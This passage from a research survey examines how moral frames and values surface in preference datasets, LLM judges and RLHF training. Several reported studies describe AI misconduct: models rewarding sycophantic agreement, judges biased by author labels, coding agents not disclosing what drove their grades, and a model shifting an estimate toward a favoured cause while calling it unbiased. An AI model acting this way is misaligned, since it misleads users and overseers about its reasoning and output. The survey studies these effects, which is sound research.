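In PRISM, asserting definite opinions lowered an answer's win rate by 8 points, and declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14. Movva and colleagues interpret this as a preference for engaging with such topics in a balanced way. Their full list of features gives this reading mixed support. Neutral discussion of religion raised the win rate by 9 points, but leaving out one side's arguments made no difference. The annotators may have cared more about a calm tone and a substantive answer than about hearing both sides.

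A neutral tone is the closest of these features to a moral frame, because a writer can change the tone without changing the advice. But PRISM's answers came from different models and differed in many ways besides tone.

When requests were harmful, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers tended to choose the refusal, while LMArena's visitors tended to choose the answer that complied, even when it was toxic or sexually explicit. The two datasets contain different requests, which may explain part of the disagreement. Still, a developer who mixes them could train a reward model on contradictory preferences about when to refuse. The disagreement is more about conduct than moral language, because refusing and complying differ in substance.

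These results are correlations, and Movva and colleagues caution that the features may not have caused the annotators' choices. Reward models can still learn from correlations. A reward model trained on LMArena data chose the safe answer in only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, accuracy rose to 46.2%. A reward model could likewise learn to penalize discussion of sustainability in answers about energy policy, where it is relevant, because annotators rejected it in answers about clothes.

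The list of features is also incomplete. When used to predict annotators' choices, the features achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. With 32 features per dataset, the method could easily miss a moral frame that appears in few answers. None of the published features isolates a change in moral language from a change in the advice.

### Counting values by hand

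*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) started from a list of values instead of searching for features. The researchers collected papers on human values from nine journals, mostly in philosophy, and grouped the values into seven categories. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 conversations from HH-RLHF, each between a person and a chatbot. Their agreement on a trial set of 200 was 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

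| Value | Share | Example of a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% | Where to get a flu vaccination |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% | Which branch of the military is largest |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% | A user who wants to rob a dentist |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% | A user who makes a racist comparison |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% | Help with anxiety around other people |
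| Well-being and peace | 5.9% | How to lose ten pounds |
| Justice and rights | 3.1% | How to buy a slave |

Obi and colleagues conclude that HH-RLHF contains much more about information than about social and civic values. But their examples suggest that the label often depends on what the user asked. One conversation about slavery, for example, counts towards justice because of its subject, whatever the chatbot replies. Each value's share of the dataset is therefore closer to a count of topics than to a measure of what annotators prefer.

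To cover the whole dataset, the researchers trained a classifier on their labels. It assigned "wisdom and knowledge" to 33.84% of the preferred conversations and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and "justice and rights" to 1.76% of each. These figures might suggest that annotators had no moral preferences. Other work has also found a small value gap in common preference datasets.

But this method had little chance of finding a preference, because the two conversations in an HH-RLHF pair are identical until the last answer, and the classifier labelled whole conversations. Obi and colleagues also trained the classifier on at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) of each conversation. If they kept that limit when they labelled the full dataset, the classifier would often have stopped before reaching the answers that differed.

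### Answers that match the user's views

A dataset can also teach a reward model to favour different values for different users. Early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which studies the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user. They then fitted a single regression with all the features.

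The regression predicted annotators' choices between new pairs of answers with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. With the other features held constant, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Annotators also favored truthful answers.

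If this pattern extends to moral language, the favoured frame would depend on the user. An answer about care might score well when a resident asking about lead pipes mentions a baby, while an answer about liberty might score higher when the resident complains about government interference. Averaging the scores across both residents would hide this, so an auditor should score the same four answers after prompts from users with different stated values. Sharma and colleagues didn't test moral frames, and agreeing with a user's opinion usually changes an answer's position as well as its framing.

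Later work suggests that the reward for agreement is real but uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to rate how much answers in three datasets agreed with users' claims. The last column of this table excludes ties.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Equal | Preferred answer agrees less | Share that agrees more, without ties |
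|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Agreement is often appropriate, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also separated valid claims from invalid ones. The preference for agreement was often strong when the user was right. For valid factual claims in both HH-RLHF and LMArena, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one about 14 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one.

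The datasets differed when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. The gap was +23.4 points in LMArena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A reward model trained on LMArena could therefore learn to favour responses that endorse a user's mistaken moral judgement, while one trained on Community Alignment could learn to slightly favour responses that challenge it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the way each project collected its data may explain some of the contrast. LMArena's visitors vote on answers to their own questions, so they may be rewarding answers that agree with them. But Community Alignment's annotators also wrote many of their own prompts, so this can't be the whole explanation. The annotators may have paid more attention to values because the project was about values. The four answers they were shown also came mostly from a single model, which could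 explain why the two answers in so many pairs were equally agreeable.

A chatbot's tendency to agree, like the preference for "freedom" or "love", can start before preference training, so a reward for agreement in the preference data doesn't mean that the data made the chatbot sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the models had learned to follow instructions, before any preference training. Preference training increased it in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

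### Are the ratings preferences at all?

Everything so far assumes that annotators' choices express something they value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether human feedback reflects genuine preferences, question this assumption. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or changed their answer when the wording changed. They sort ratings into four categories:

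- A **non-attitude** is a rating from someone who has no preference but has to give an answer.
- A **constructed preference** is one that the annotator forms on the spot, based on whatever seems important at that moment.
- A **measurement artifact** comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or careless reading.
- A **genuine preference** reflects the annotator's values or tastes, even if these are not fully settled.

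The researchers searched PRISM for cases where an annotator had scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference.

One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which Ghafouri and colleagues count as a non-attitude. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference, because a reader could see the answer as balanced or as evasive. Their one example of a genuine preference is an annotator who gave 63 and 85 to a chatbot's reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

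These proportions don't apply to PRISM as a whole, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistent scores. PRISM's annotators also rated several answers side by side, so a plain greeting might get 100 next to three bad replies and 10 next to three good ones, even if the annotator's taste had not changed. Reward models learn from comparisons, and an annotator whose scores vary can still rank answers the same way each time.

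Ghafouri and colleagues found similar problems in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. When an annotator rated two prompts that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

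The less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results in one direction. The scale could partly explain this difference, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

PRISM's annotators also rarely mention values when they explain their choices. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, used a language model to classify the written feedback on PRISM conversations about values and controversial topics. Annotators cited agreement with their values in 11.4% of this feedback, helpfulness in 55.7% and factual accuracy in 29.5%. They didn't cite values steadily more often as the values in the two answers grew further apart. The share was 5.7% for the quarter of answer pairs with the most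 similar values, 15.5% and 13.9% for the middle two quarters, and 10.4% for the quarter with the most different values. People don't always know or state why they prefer an answer, so these figures may understate the role of values.

A pattern in a dataset is therefore weak evidence of a moral preference among its annotators. Suppose annotators choose the care version of the lead-pipe advice over the liberty version 62% of the time. Every annotator might mildly prefer care, or 24% might always choose care while the other 76% have no view and choose at random. Both groups would produce the 62% figure, and a reward model could learn the same frame preference from either. But a developer who defends that preference as the annotators' shared values would be wrong about most of the second group.

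More annotators per question wouldn't be enough to tell these cases apart. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, which shows how much people disagree but not whether each person would make the same choice again. A researcher could test this by showing each annotator several matched pairs twice, some weeks apart, with the order swapped and the moral sentence paraphrased. Annotators with a real preference for care should mostly choose it again, while those without one should switch about half the time.

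## Do language models used as judges favour particular frames?

An LLM judge's preferences come from its training and the instructions in its prompt. Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, but agreement can't rule out a frame preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that judges may copy people's sensitivity to framing, which would make them agree with people even more often.

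No published study appears to have had language models score the same argument written in both liberal and conservative moral terms, even in essay grading, where this would be easy to test. The closest experiments change only the stated author of a text, or rewrite an answer in a different style. They show that judges respond to features they should ignore, which makes a frame effect plausible, but they don't measure it.

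### Identical texts with different authors

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, varied only the stated author of a text and kept its wording the same, which no test of moral language can do. They had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) write 50 statements each on 24 topics, such as pandemic lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. The prompt either named no author or attributed the statement to a person of unstated nationality, a person from France, China or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models, often falsely.

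Average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater when the prompt named no author. It fell in all four models when the prompt attributed the text to "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, about 6 points across all topics. On the three topics in international relations, its agreement fell by 24 points and Grok 2's by 14, while o3-mini's and Mistral's fell by less than 5.

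One statement called for the recognition of Taiwan as an independent state. DeepSeek's agreement was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. It seems to have used the author's nationality to decide what the author should have written. DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements on the war in Gaza when they were attributed to Chinese authors, so it did not penalise these authors uniformly.

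These ratings measure agreement, and a judge can rate an answer it disagrees with as high quality. A stated author is also different from a moral frame, though a frame can suggest who wrote the answer. A judge might assume a conservative wrote the lead-pipe answer about "the good order our elders left us" and score it accordingly, even if the prompt names no author.

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) comes closer to grading, because the models had to rate how strong arguments were. In one experiment, the gap between a model's ratings of the arguments for and against a policy varied widely with the surrounding conditions, even though the arguments stayed the same. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 4 Small. In another experiment, most models' ratings did not match the original human study's distinction between strong and weak arguments.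 If a judge can't reliably tell strong political arguments from weak ones, irrelevant features can have more influence on its score.

Labels also affect quality scores. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score answers to questions from nine benchmarks on a scale of 1 to 10. Four of the seven manipulations left the answer unchanged, and each added one label: the name of a strong or weak model, a claim about what most reviewers thought, a claim that somebody had carefully revised the answer, or a note on the author's social group. Across all seven manipulations, negative cues lowered scores more than positive cues raised them.

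Xu and colleagues also examined the internal states of three open judges. For each kind of cue, they found a direction in which the states shifted when the cue lowered the score. Shifting the states for an ordinary answer in that direction made the judge score it as if the cue were there. Random shifts of the same size had roughly a tenth of the effect. The cue therefore seems to act through a consistent internal feature, at least where it changes the score, though Xu and colleagues did not test moral language.

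Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested labels in a more realistic setting. They asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to grade a file of answers. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to several models. Both agents gave higher scores to answers attributed to more capable models. Claude Code also scored answers higher when they were attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 than to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Codex did the reverse on one of the two datasets. The agents' reports to the user mostly gave no sign that the labels had affected the scores.

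### The same content in a different style

Changing the style of an answer is closer to changing its moral frame, because the wording changes. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions, divided equally between mathematics, programming and argumentative essays. They made three altered versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with non-native phrasing, for 180 in total. In one informal algebra answer, the student writes "boom x = 4".

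Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded everything from 1 to 10. The prompt told them to ignore grammar, spelling, writing style and informal language. The essays lost marks anyway:

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama | Points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 (*d* = 4.25) | 1.20 (*d* = 2.29) |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 (*d* = 2.30) | 0.90 (*d* = 2.92) |
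| Grammar errors | 0.60 (*d* = 1.19) | 0.30 (*d* = 0.64) |

The values of *d* are so large partly because they appear to have been calculated by dividing the mean gap by the standard deviation of the gaps, which is small when the penalty is consistent. Since the scores are whole numbers, Qwen's result for non-native phrasing implies that 18 of the 20 essays lost exactly one point and two lost none, which gives a *d* of 2.92.

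In mathematics and programming, only one of the twelve comparisons was statistically significant, which could easily happen by chance. A judge can check whether *x* is 4 however the student words it, but an essay has no single correct answer to check, so the judge has to rely on its general impression. Most moral and political advice is more like the essays than the mathematics problems.

Rewriting an essay in a different style is more likely to change its content than rewriting the answer to a sum. Slang can make an argument vaguer or less convincing, and a grader could reasonably mark it down for that. The study used only 20 essay questions and two models from 2024, and none of the rewrites changed the moral considerations in an essay.

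Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, along with eight typed decision models, most of which are language models adapted to return a probability for each option without writing text. To test emotional tone, they had the judges compare two answers to a mathematics or science question. Both answers were meant to be correct, but one was clearer. A language model had rewritten one of the two in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

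Lukassen and colleagues sent the original prompt twice to separate the effect of the rewrite from chance. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after the rewrite. If 30% of verdicts changed after a rewrite and 4% changed on repetition, the effect would be 26 percentage points.

Tone affected the typed decision models more than any other cue. A typical one chose the clearer answer 99% of the time, but only 42% when that answer had an emotional tone. The LLM judges from 2026 were less biased overall and hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places, so position bias may be less of a problem in current judges than in those from earlier studies. But both kinds of judge tended to make mistakes on the same prompts.

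The judges had instructions to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names, but apparently not the answers' tone. A judge that marks down an angry explanation of a sum may be applying a sensible standard of helpfulness. The result still matters for moral frames because they often differ in tone as well.

### When values influence a factual estimate

A judge could also favour a frame because it favours the values behind it. Betley and colleagues tested whether models' values affect answers that should depend only on facts. In their donation bet, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of some quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that a bet with a friend depends on the estimate. They will donate to a good cause if it is above a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. A second version of the prompt swaps the two causes.

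The threshold is the model's own median estimate when the prompt doesn't mention a bet. If the bet has no effect, about half of the estimates should fall on the side that helps the good cause. For a share *p* on that side, averaged over the two versions, the measure is

$$\text{bias} = 2(p - 0.5)$$

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, which means roughly 90% of their estimates helped the good cause. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16, which means 58% of its estimates did.

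Gemini and Qwen models often wrote in their reasoning that they were aiming to help the good cause, while Claude models mostly denied any influence. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, and Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million. The summary of its reasoning shows it lowering the estimate to 48 million, which it called "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed", then to 41 million and finally to 36 million.

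The bias may partly reflect a tendency to please the user or spare them embarrassment, rather than moral values alone. It was as high or nearly as high when the only consequence was that the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked. Claude models also favoured estimates that let the user, rather than the friend, choose the charity.

The models in the donation bet did not grade anything, and the prompts differed in their consequences rather than their moral vocabulary. The bet is still relevant to judges because a model can write that it is unbiased while its answers shift consistently in one direction. Developers often ask a judge to justify its score, and they might take a justification that mentions only accuracy and clarity as evidence that moral language had no effect. Comparing the judge's scores across matched pairs would reveal a consistent shift even if its explanations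 didn't mention one.

### Why a judge's own views are not enough

Many studies ask language models for their own moral views, which is easier than testing how they grade. In the Kirgis study described earlier, 21 models rated 116 short scenarios and gave care, fairness and liberty more weight than American adults did, and the other foundations less. The largest difference was on loyalty, especially for OpenAI's models. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. In one scenario, for example, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly the company did last year. For most developers, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings.

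These models would not necessarily score the care version of the lead-pipe advice higher than the loyalty version, because rating an act and rating a text are different tasks. A model that rates laughing at an amputee as very wrong would not obviously prefer one of two answers that both recommend replacing the pipes. It might score the care version higher because it gives care more weight. It might also score that version lower, either for being sentimental or because it applies a stricter standard to moral concerns it weights heavily.

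A model's answers to moral questionnaires may not be stable enough to predict how it grades. Kirgis cites earlier work in which models took two surveys based on the same moral foundations and the results were significantly inconsistent. If a model's moral profile changes between questionnaires, it may also change when the model grades essays.

There is some reason to expect a connection, though. Kirgis also analysed the models' written justifications and found that their moral language differed in similar ways to their ratings. For instance, the xAI models used the language of care and fairness less than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did. A judge that favours writing like its own could therefore favour the moral language it uses most. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an LLM judge's prior beliefs also played a significant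 role in its verdicts on subjective questions. However, those beliefs are positions, so this is not evidence about frames.

### Judges that measure political even-handedness

Developers also use LLM judges to check whether other models treat political sides equally. A preference in the judge could distort the results.

In Anthropic's paired prompts method, a model receives the same request from two opposing sides, such as a request for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it. According to *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness*, the company used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with tasks including essays, analysis and humour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses for even-handedness, for whether they acknowledged opposing perspectives, and for refusals.

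In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) adapted this rubric to study how the language of a prompt affects political neutrality. To grade even-handedness, the judge reads both conversations and decides whether the model helped the first side more, helped the second side more, or treated them alike. The two responses can differ in content, and refusing both requests counts as equal treatment.

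The judge also has to assess quality, which for arguments means evidence and persuasiveness. The rubric's examples of persuasive writing include "appeals to values, fears, hopes, fairness, identity", so a frame preference could affect this assessment. Suppose a model writes two equally good essays on immigration, one about compassion for refugees and one about loyalty to fellow citizens. A judge that rates appeals to compassion as more persuasive might decide that the model helped the first side more. But the essays also take opposite positions, so the verdict alone isn't enough to tell whether the judge responded to the frame or the position.

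Amayuelas and colleagues had 11 models write for and against 14 topics in 16 languages. Their main measure of neutrality didn't use a judge, but Gemini 3 Flash graded 12,318 pairs for even-handedness. It found unequal treatment in 14.5%, most often on gender, immigration and climate change. In the unequal pairs, it judged that the model had helped the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. "Supporting" means in favour of whatever the prompt named, such as environmental policies or defence operations, so it doesn't correspond to one political direction.

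Before settling on Gemini, they compared it with Cohere's Command-A and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on 2,419 pairs that all three had graded. The proportion of even-handed pairs ranged from 85.9% under Gemini to 97.2% under GPT-5.4-mini, so Gemini found about five times as many unequal pairs in the same texts. The judges' verdicts on individual pairs also differed:

| Judges compared | Agreement on even-handedness (κ) | Correlation on refusals | Correlation on hedging |
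|---|---|---|---|
| Command-A and Gemini | 0.20 | −0.35 | 0.65 |
| Command-A and GPT-5.4-mini | 0.61 | −0.49 | 0.61 |
| Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Command-A's negative correlations on refusals suggest that it applied the refusal scale in reverse. It also rated its own responses as even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges did on the same pairs. Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini did not clearly favour their own responses.

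Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini seem to disagree mostly because they interpreted the rubric differently. The researchers checked 12 pairs in which Gemini had found unequal treatment and GPT-5.4-mini had not, and they agreed with Gemini on 11. In some pairs, the model being graded listed the arguments the user asked for and then rebutted each one. GPT-5.4-mini counted this as help because the response contained substantial text.

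Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a similar result with another OpenAI model, GPT-5, which regraded a sample of 250 prompts. The two sets of grades differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one response seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. In both studies, changing the judge changed what counted as equal treatment, which could alter the results even if neither judge had a political or moral preference.

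In Amayuelas and colleagues' study, the three judges agreed on which topics had the most unequal pairs and on which side the models favoured. The judges could share a bias, but the researchers also found an imbalance in the same direction without relying on a judge. They searched the responses for refusal phrases, checked the matches by hand, and found that the models had refused to write the opposing case 2.86 times as often as the supporting case. At least part of the imbalance therefore came from the models that wrote the responses.

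Agreement between judges is weaker evidence without such a check. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges to score the political lean of models' responses, with positive scores for the left and negative scores for the right. As a calibration test, the judges scored three responses written to be clearly left-leaning, clearly right-leaning and balanced. On average, they gave the left-leaning response +50.1, the right-leaning response −62.3 and the balanced response +15.5. In the main study, the judges agreed closely, with κ between 0.84 and 0.91.

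All three judges may place the political centre too far to the right and so rate a balanced response as left-leaning, or the balanced response may have leaned left. One response of each kind isn't enough to tell which, and high agreement doesn't help because the judges could all have the same bias. The scores also measure a response's political position, not its quality, so they don't show that the judges would give higher marks to either side.

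Judges can also disagree widely about individual texts and still rank two sources the same way. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four judges rate the neutrality of articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%. Yet all four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia more biased on average. The difference was smallest in Grok's ratings (0.041 points, compared with 0.239 in Claude's), which could reflect leniency towards its own writing. The two articles about a politician differ in facts, sources and length as well as language, so this is evidence about how stable the judges' rankings are, not about whether they favour particular frames.

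The question is difficult partly because, as Anthropic acknowledged in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias". OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* uses its own five measures, including one for language that dismisses the user's political viewpoint. A model could treat two sides' requests equally and still do badly on that measure.

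### A case where identity hardly mattered

The best evidence that a judge can ignore a politically loaded cue comes from *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether seven open models treat countries equally when analysing imaginary violations of international law. Each pair of prompts described the same events but swapped the aggressor and the target, so that Russia attacked Ukraine in one version and Ukraine attacked Russia in the other. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two responses and scored five kinds of inconsistency, including loaded language and the assignment of responsibility, from 0 to 3 each, for a total of up to 15.

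All seven models were less consistent about countries in conflict or tension than about fictional countries and those without recent conflicts. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. Claude's associations with Russia or Ukraine might have produced some of this difference, so Abboud and colleagues had Claude rescore a subset of pairs with the country names hidden.

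Hiding the names hardly changed the scores. Agreement between the masked and original scores was 0.97, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.99 when Claude scored the same unmasked pairs again. Hiding the names lowered scores by 0.20 points more for countries in conflict or tension than for fictional countries. That difference is small compared with Qwen's 2.11, but it would be 40% of Gemma's 0.50 if it applied equally to every model.

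A second judge, GLM-4.7, gave scores 1.52 to 2.17 points higher than Claude's but ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.93). The two judges' scores led to the same statistical conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. Claude also agreed fairly well with two human annotators. On a random sample of pairs, its agreement with them was 0.69, compared with 0.81 between the annotators. On a larger set that included pairs chosen as likely to cause disagreement, its agreement with them was 0.50, compared with 0.75 between the annotators.

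This is compatible with Germani and Spitale's finding that a nationality can greatly change a model's rating. Their models rated how far they agreed with a single statement, and the prompt named the author's country. In *Poli-Bias*, the judge measured how much two responses differed, and both countries appeared in both responses. A judge that favoured one country could still measure that difference accurately. The rubric also required the judge to support each score with quotations, which may have made the scores depend less on a general impression. The two studies also used different models, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

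Masking would be much harder to use against a frame preference. Abboud and colleagues could hide a country's name and leave the rest of the response almost intact. But the moral frame in the lead-pipe advice takes up a full sentence, and in most real answers moral language appears throughout the argument, so removing it would mean rewriting the text the judge is supposed to score.

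## Does a grader's preference change the values of the model trained on it?

In theory, training on a grader with a small preference for some feature can produce a policy that shows that feature almost every time. In experiments, the results have ranged from almost no change to complete adoption, depending on the data, the algorithm and the model's earlier training. Nobody appears to have measured a moral frame's effect on a grader's scores and then checked whether a policy trained on those scores used the frame more. The existing experiments tracked other features, mostly political positions, so they are indirect evidence about moral frames.

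### How far the ideal policy would shift

RLHF trains a policy to earn a high reward, minus a KL penalty of weight *β* for moving away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the policy that strikes the best possible balance between the two. In this ideal policy, an answer's probability $\pi_{\text{trained}}$ is proportional to its starting probability $\pi_{\text{start}}$ times $e^{r/\beta}$, the formula that Christian and colleagues used to compare Gemma with Llama. The odds between two answers therefore depend on their starting odds, the gap between their rewards and *β*:

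$$\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(\text{care})}{\pi_{\text{trained}}(\text{liberty})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{care})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{liberty})} \times e^{(r_{\text{care}} - r_{\text{liberty}})/\beta}$$

Suppose that before training, a policy gives the lead-pipe advice in the care frame half the time and in the liberty frame the other half, and the reward model scores the care version 0.5 higher. If *β* is 0.5, the odds of the care frame become *e*, or about 2.72 to 1, so the trained policy uses it in 73% of its answers. If *β* is 0.1, the odds become *e*⁵, or about 148 to 1, and the share rises to 99.3%.

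| *β* | Care share after training, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The penalty determines where the shift stops. With *β* at 0.5, moving from 50% to 73% care raises the average reward by 0.116 and adds a penalty of 0.055. Moving to 100% would raise the reward by 0.25 but add a penalty of 0.35, so the ideal policy doesn't go that far. With *β* at 0.1, the penalty for the full move is only 0.07.

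When *β* is 1, the policy uses the care frame 62% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the care version would win the same share of comparisons. A lower *β* makes the preference stronger in the policy than it was in the annotators' choices, and developers often use a *β* of 0.1 or less. These figures assume that the developer doesn't rescale the reward model's scores. Rescaling them changes the gap, which has the same effect as changing *β*.

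### Picking the best of several answers

A grader can also influence a model's output through best-of-*n* selection, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the grader picks the one with the highest score. The developer can show that answer to the user or add it to a training set. If all the answers are equally good and each frame is equally likely, a liberty answer is picked only when all *n* answers use the liberty frame:

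$$P(\text{care}) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

A care answer is therefore chosen 75% of the time with two answers, 94% with four and 99.6% with eight. The size of the score gap makes no difference, so a reward model that adds 0.001 to every care answer has the same effect as one that adds 3 points.

Differences in quality weaken this effect. Suppose differences in quality make scores vary with a standard deviation of 1, while the care frame adds 0.5. The highest-scoring of four answers then uses the care frame 63% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 16 uses it 71% of the time. Quality doesn't weaken the effect on the ideal policy if answers in the two frames have the same distribution of quality, because the odds of using the care frame then shift by the same factor at every level of quality.

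### Supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's stances

Real training may stop well short of the ideal policy. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how models' expressed values changed at each stage of training. The study started with four models that had only been pretrained, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate example answers. Some trained on WildChat, which has about 256,000 examples from real people's conversations with a chatbot. Others trained on Alpaca, which has about 47,000 pairs of instructions and answers written mostly by an OpenAI model. The second stage was preference training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated ratings, or on HH-RLHF.

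To measure values, Bhatia and colleagues used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

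Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca hardly changed that probability but raised the model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.15.

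The datasets differed in the same way. Among examples related to the 11 topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Neither dataset's creators set out to teach a model political stances.

Preference training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF changed the stances less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as "minimal to no value drift", but their UltraFeedback results suggest that this understates the change. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed under proximal policy optimisation (PPO), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the policy with its starting point.

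| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

A rise of 20 to 27 percentage points in a model's chance of supporting climate action is a noticeable change. SimPO's shift on immigration is slightly larger than the 0.15 that counts as an effect of supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca. Nearly all of the increase in support under PPO and SimPO came from answers that had been neutral, so the models may have learned to take a side more often without reversing any opinion.

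### Preference data with opposing positions

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that ordinary preference data have little effect because the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. They estimated the stance of both answers in each pair and found little difference in most pairs from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF.

To test a large gap, they had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer was always the preferred one, and in the other version the opposing answer was. These are the changes in the probability of the preferred stance for the Llama model that had trained on WildChat:

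| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
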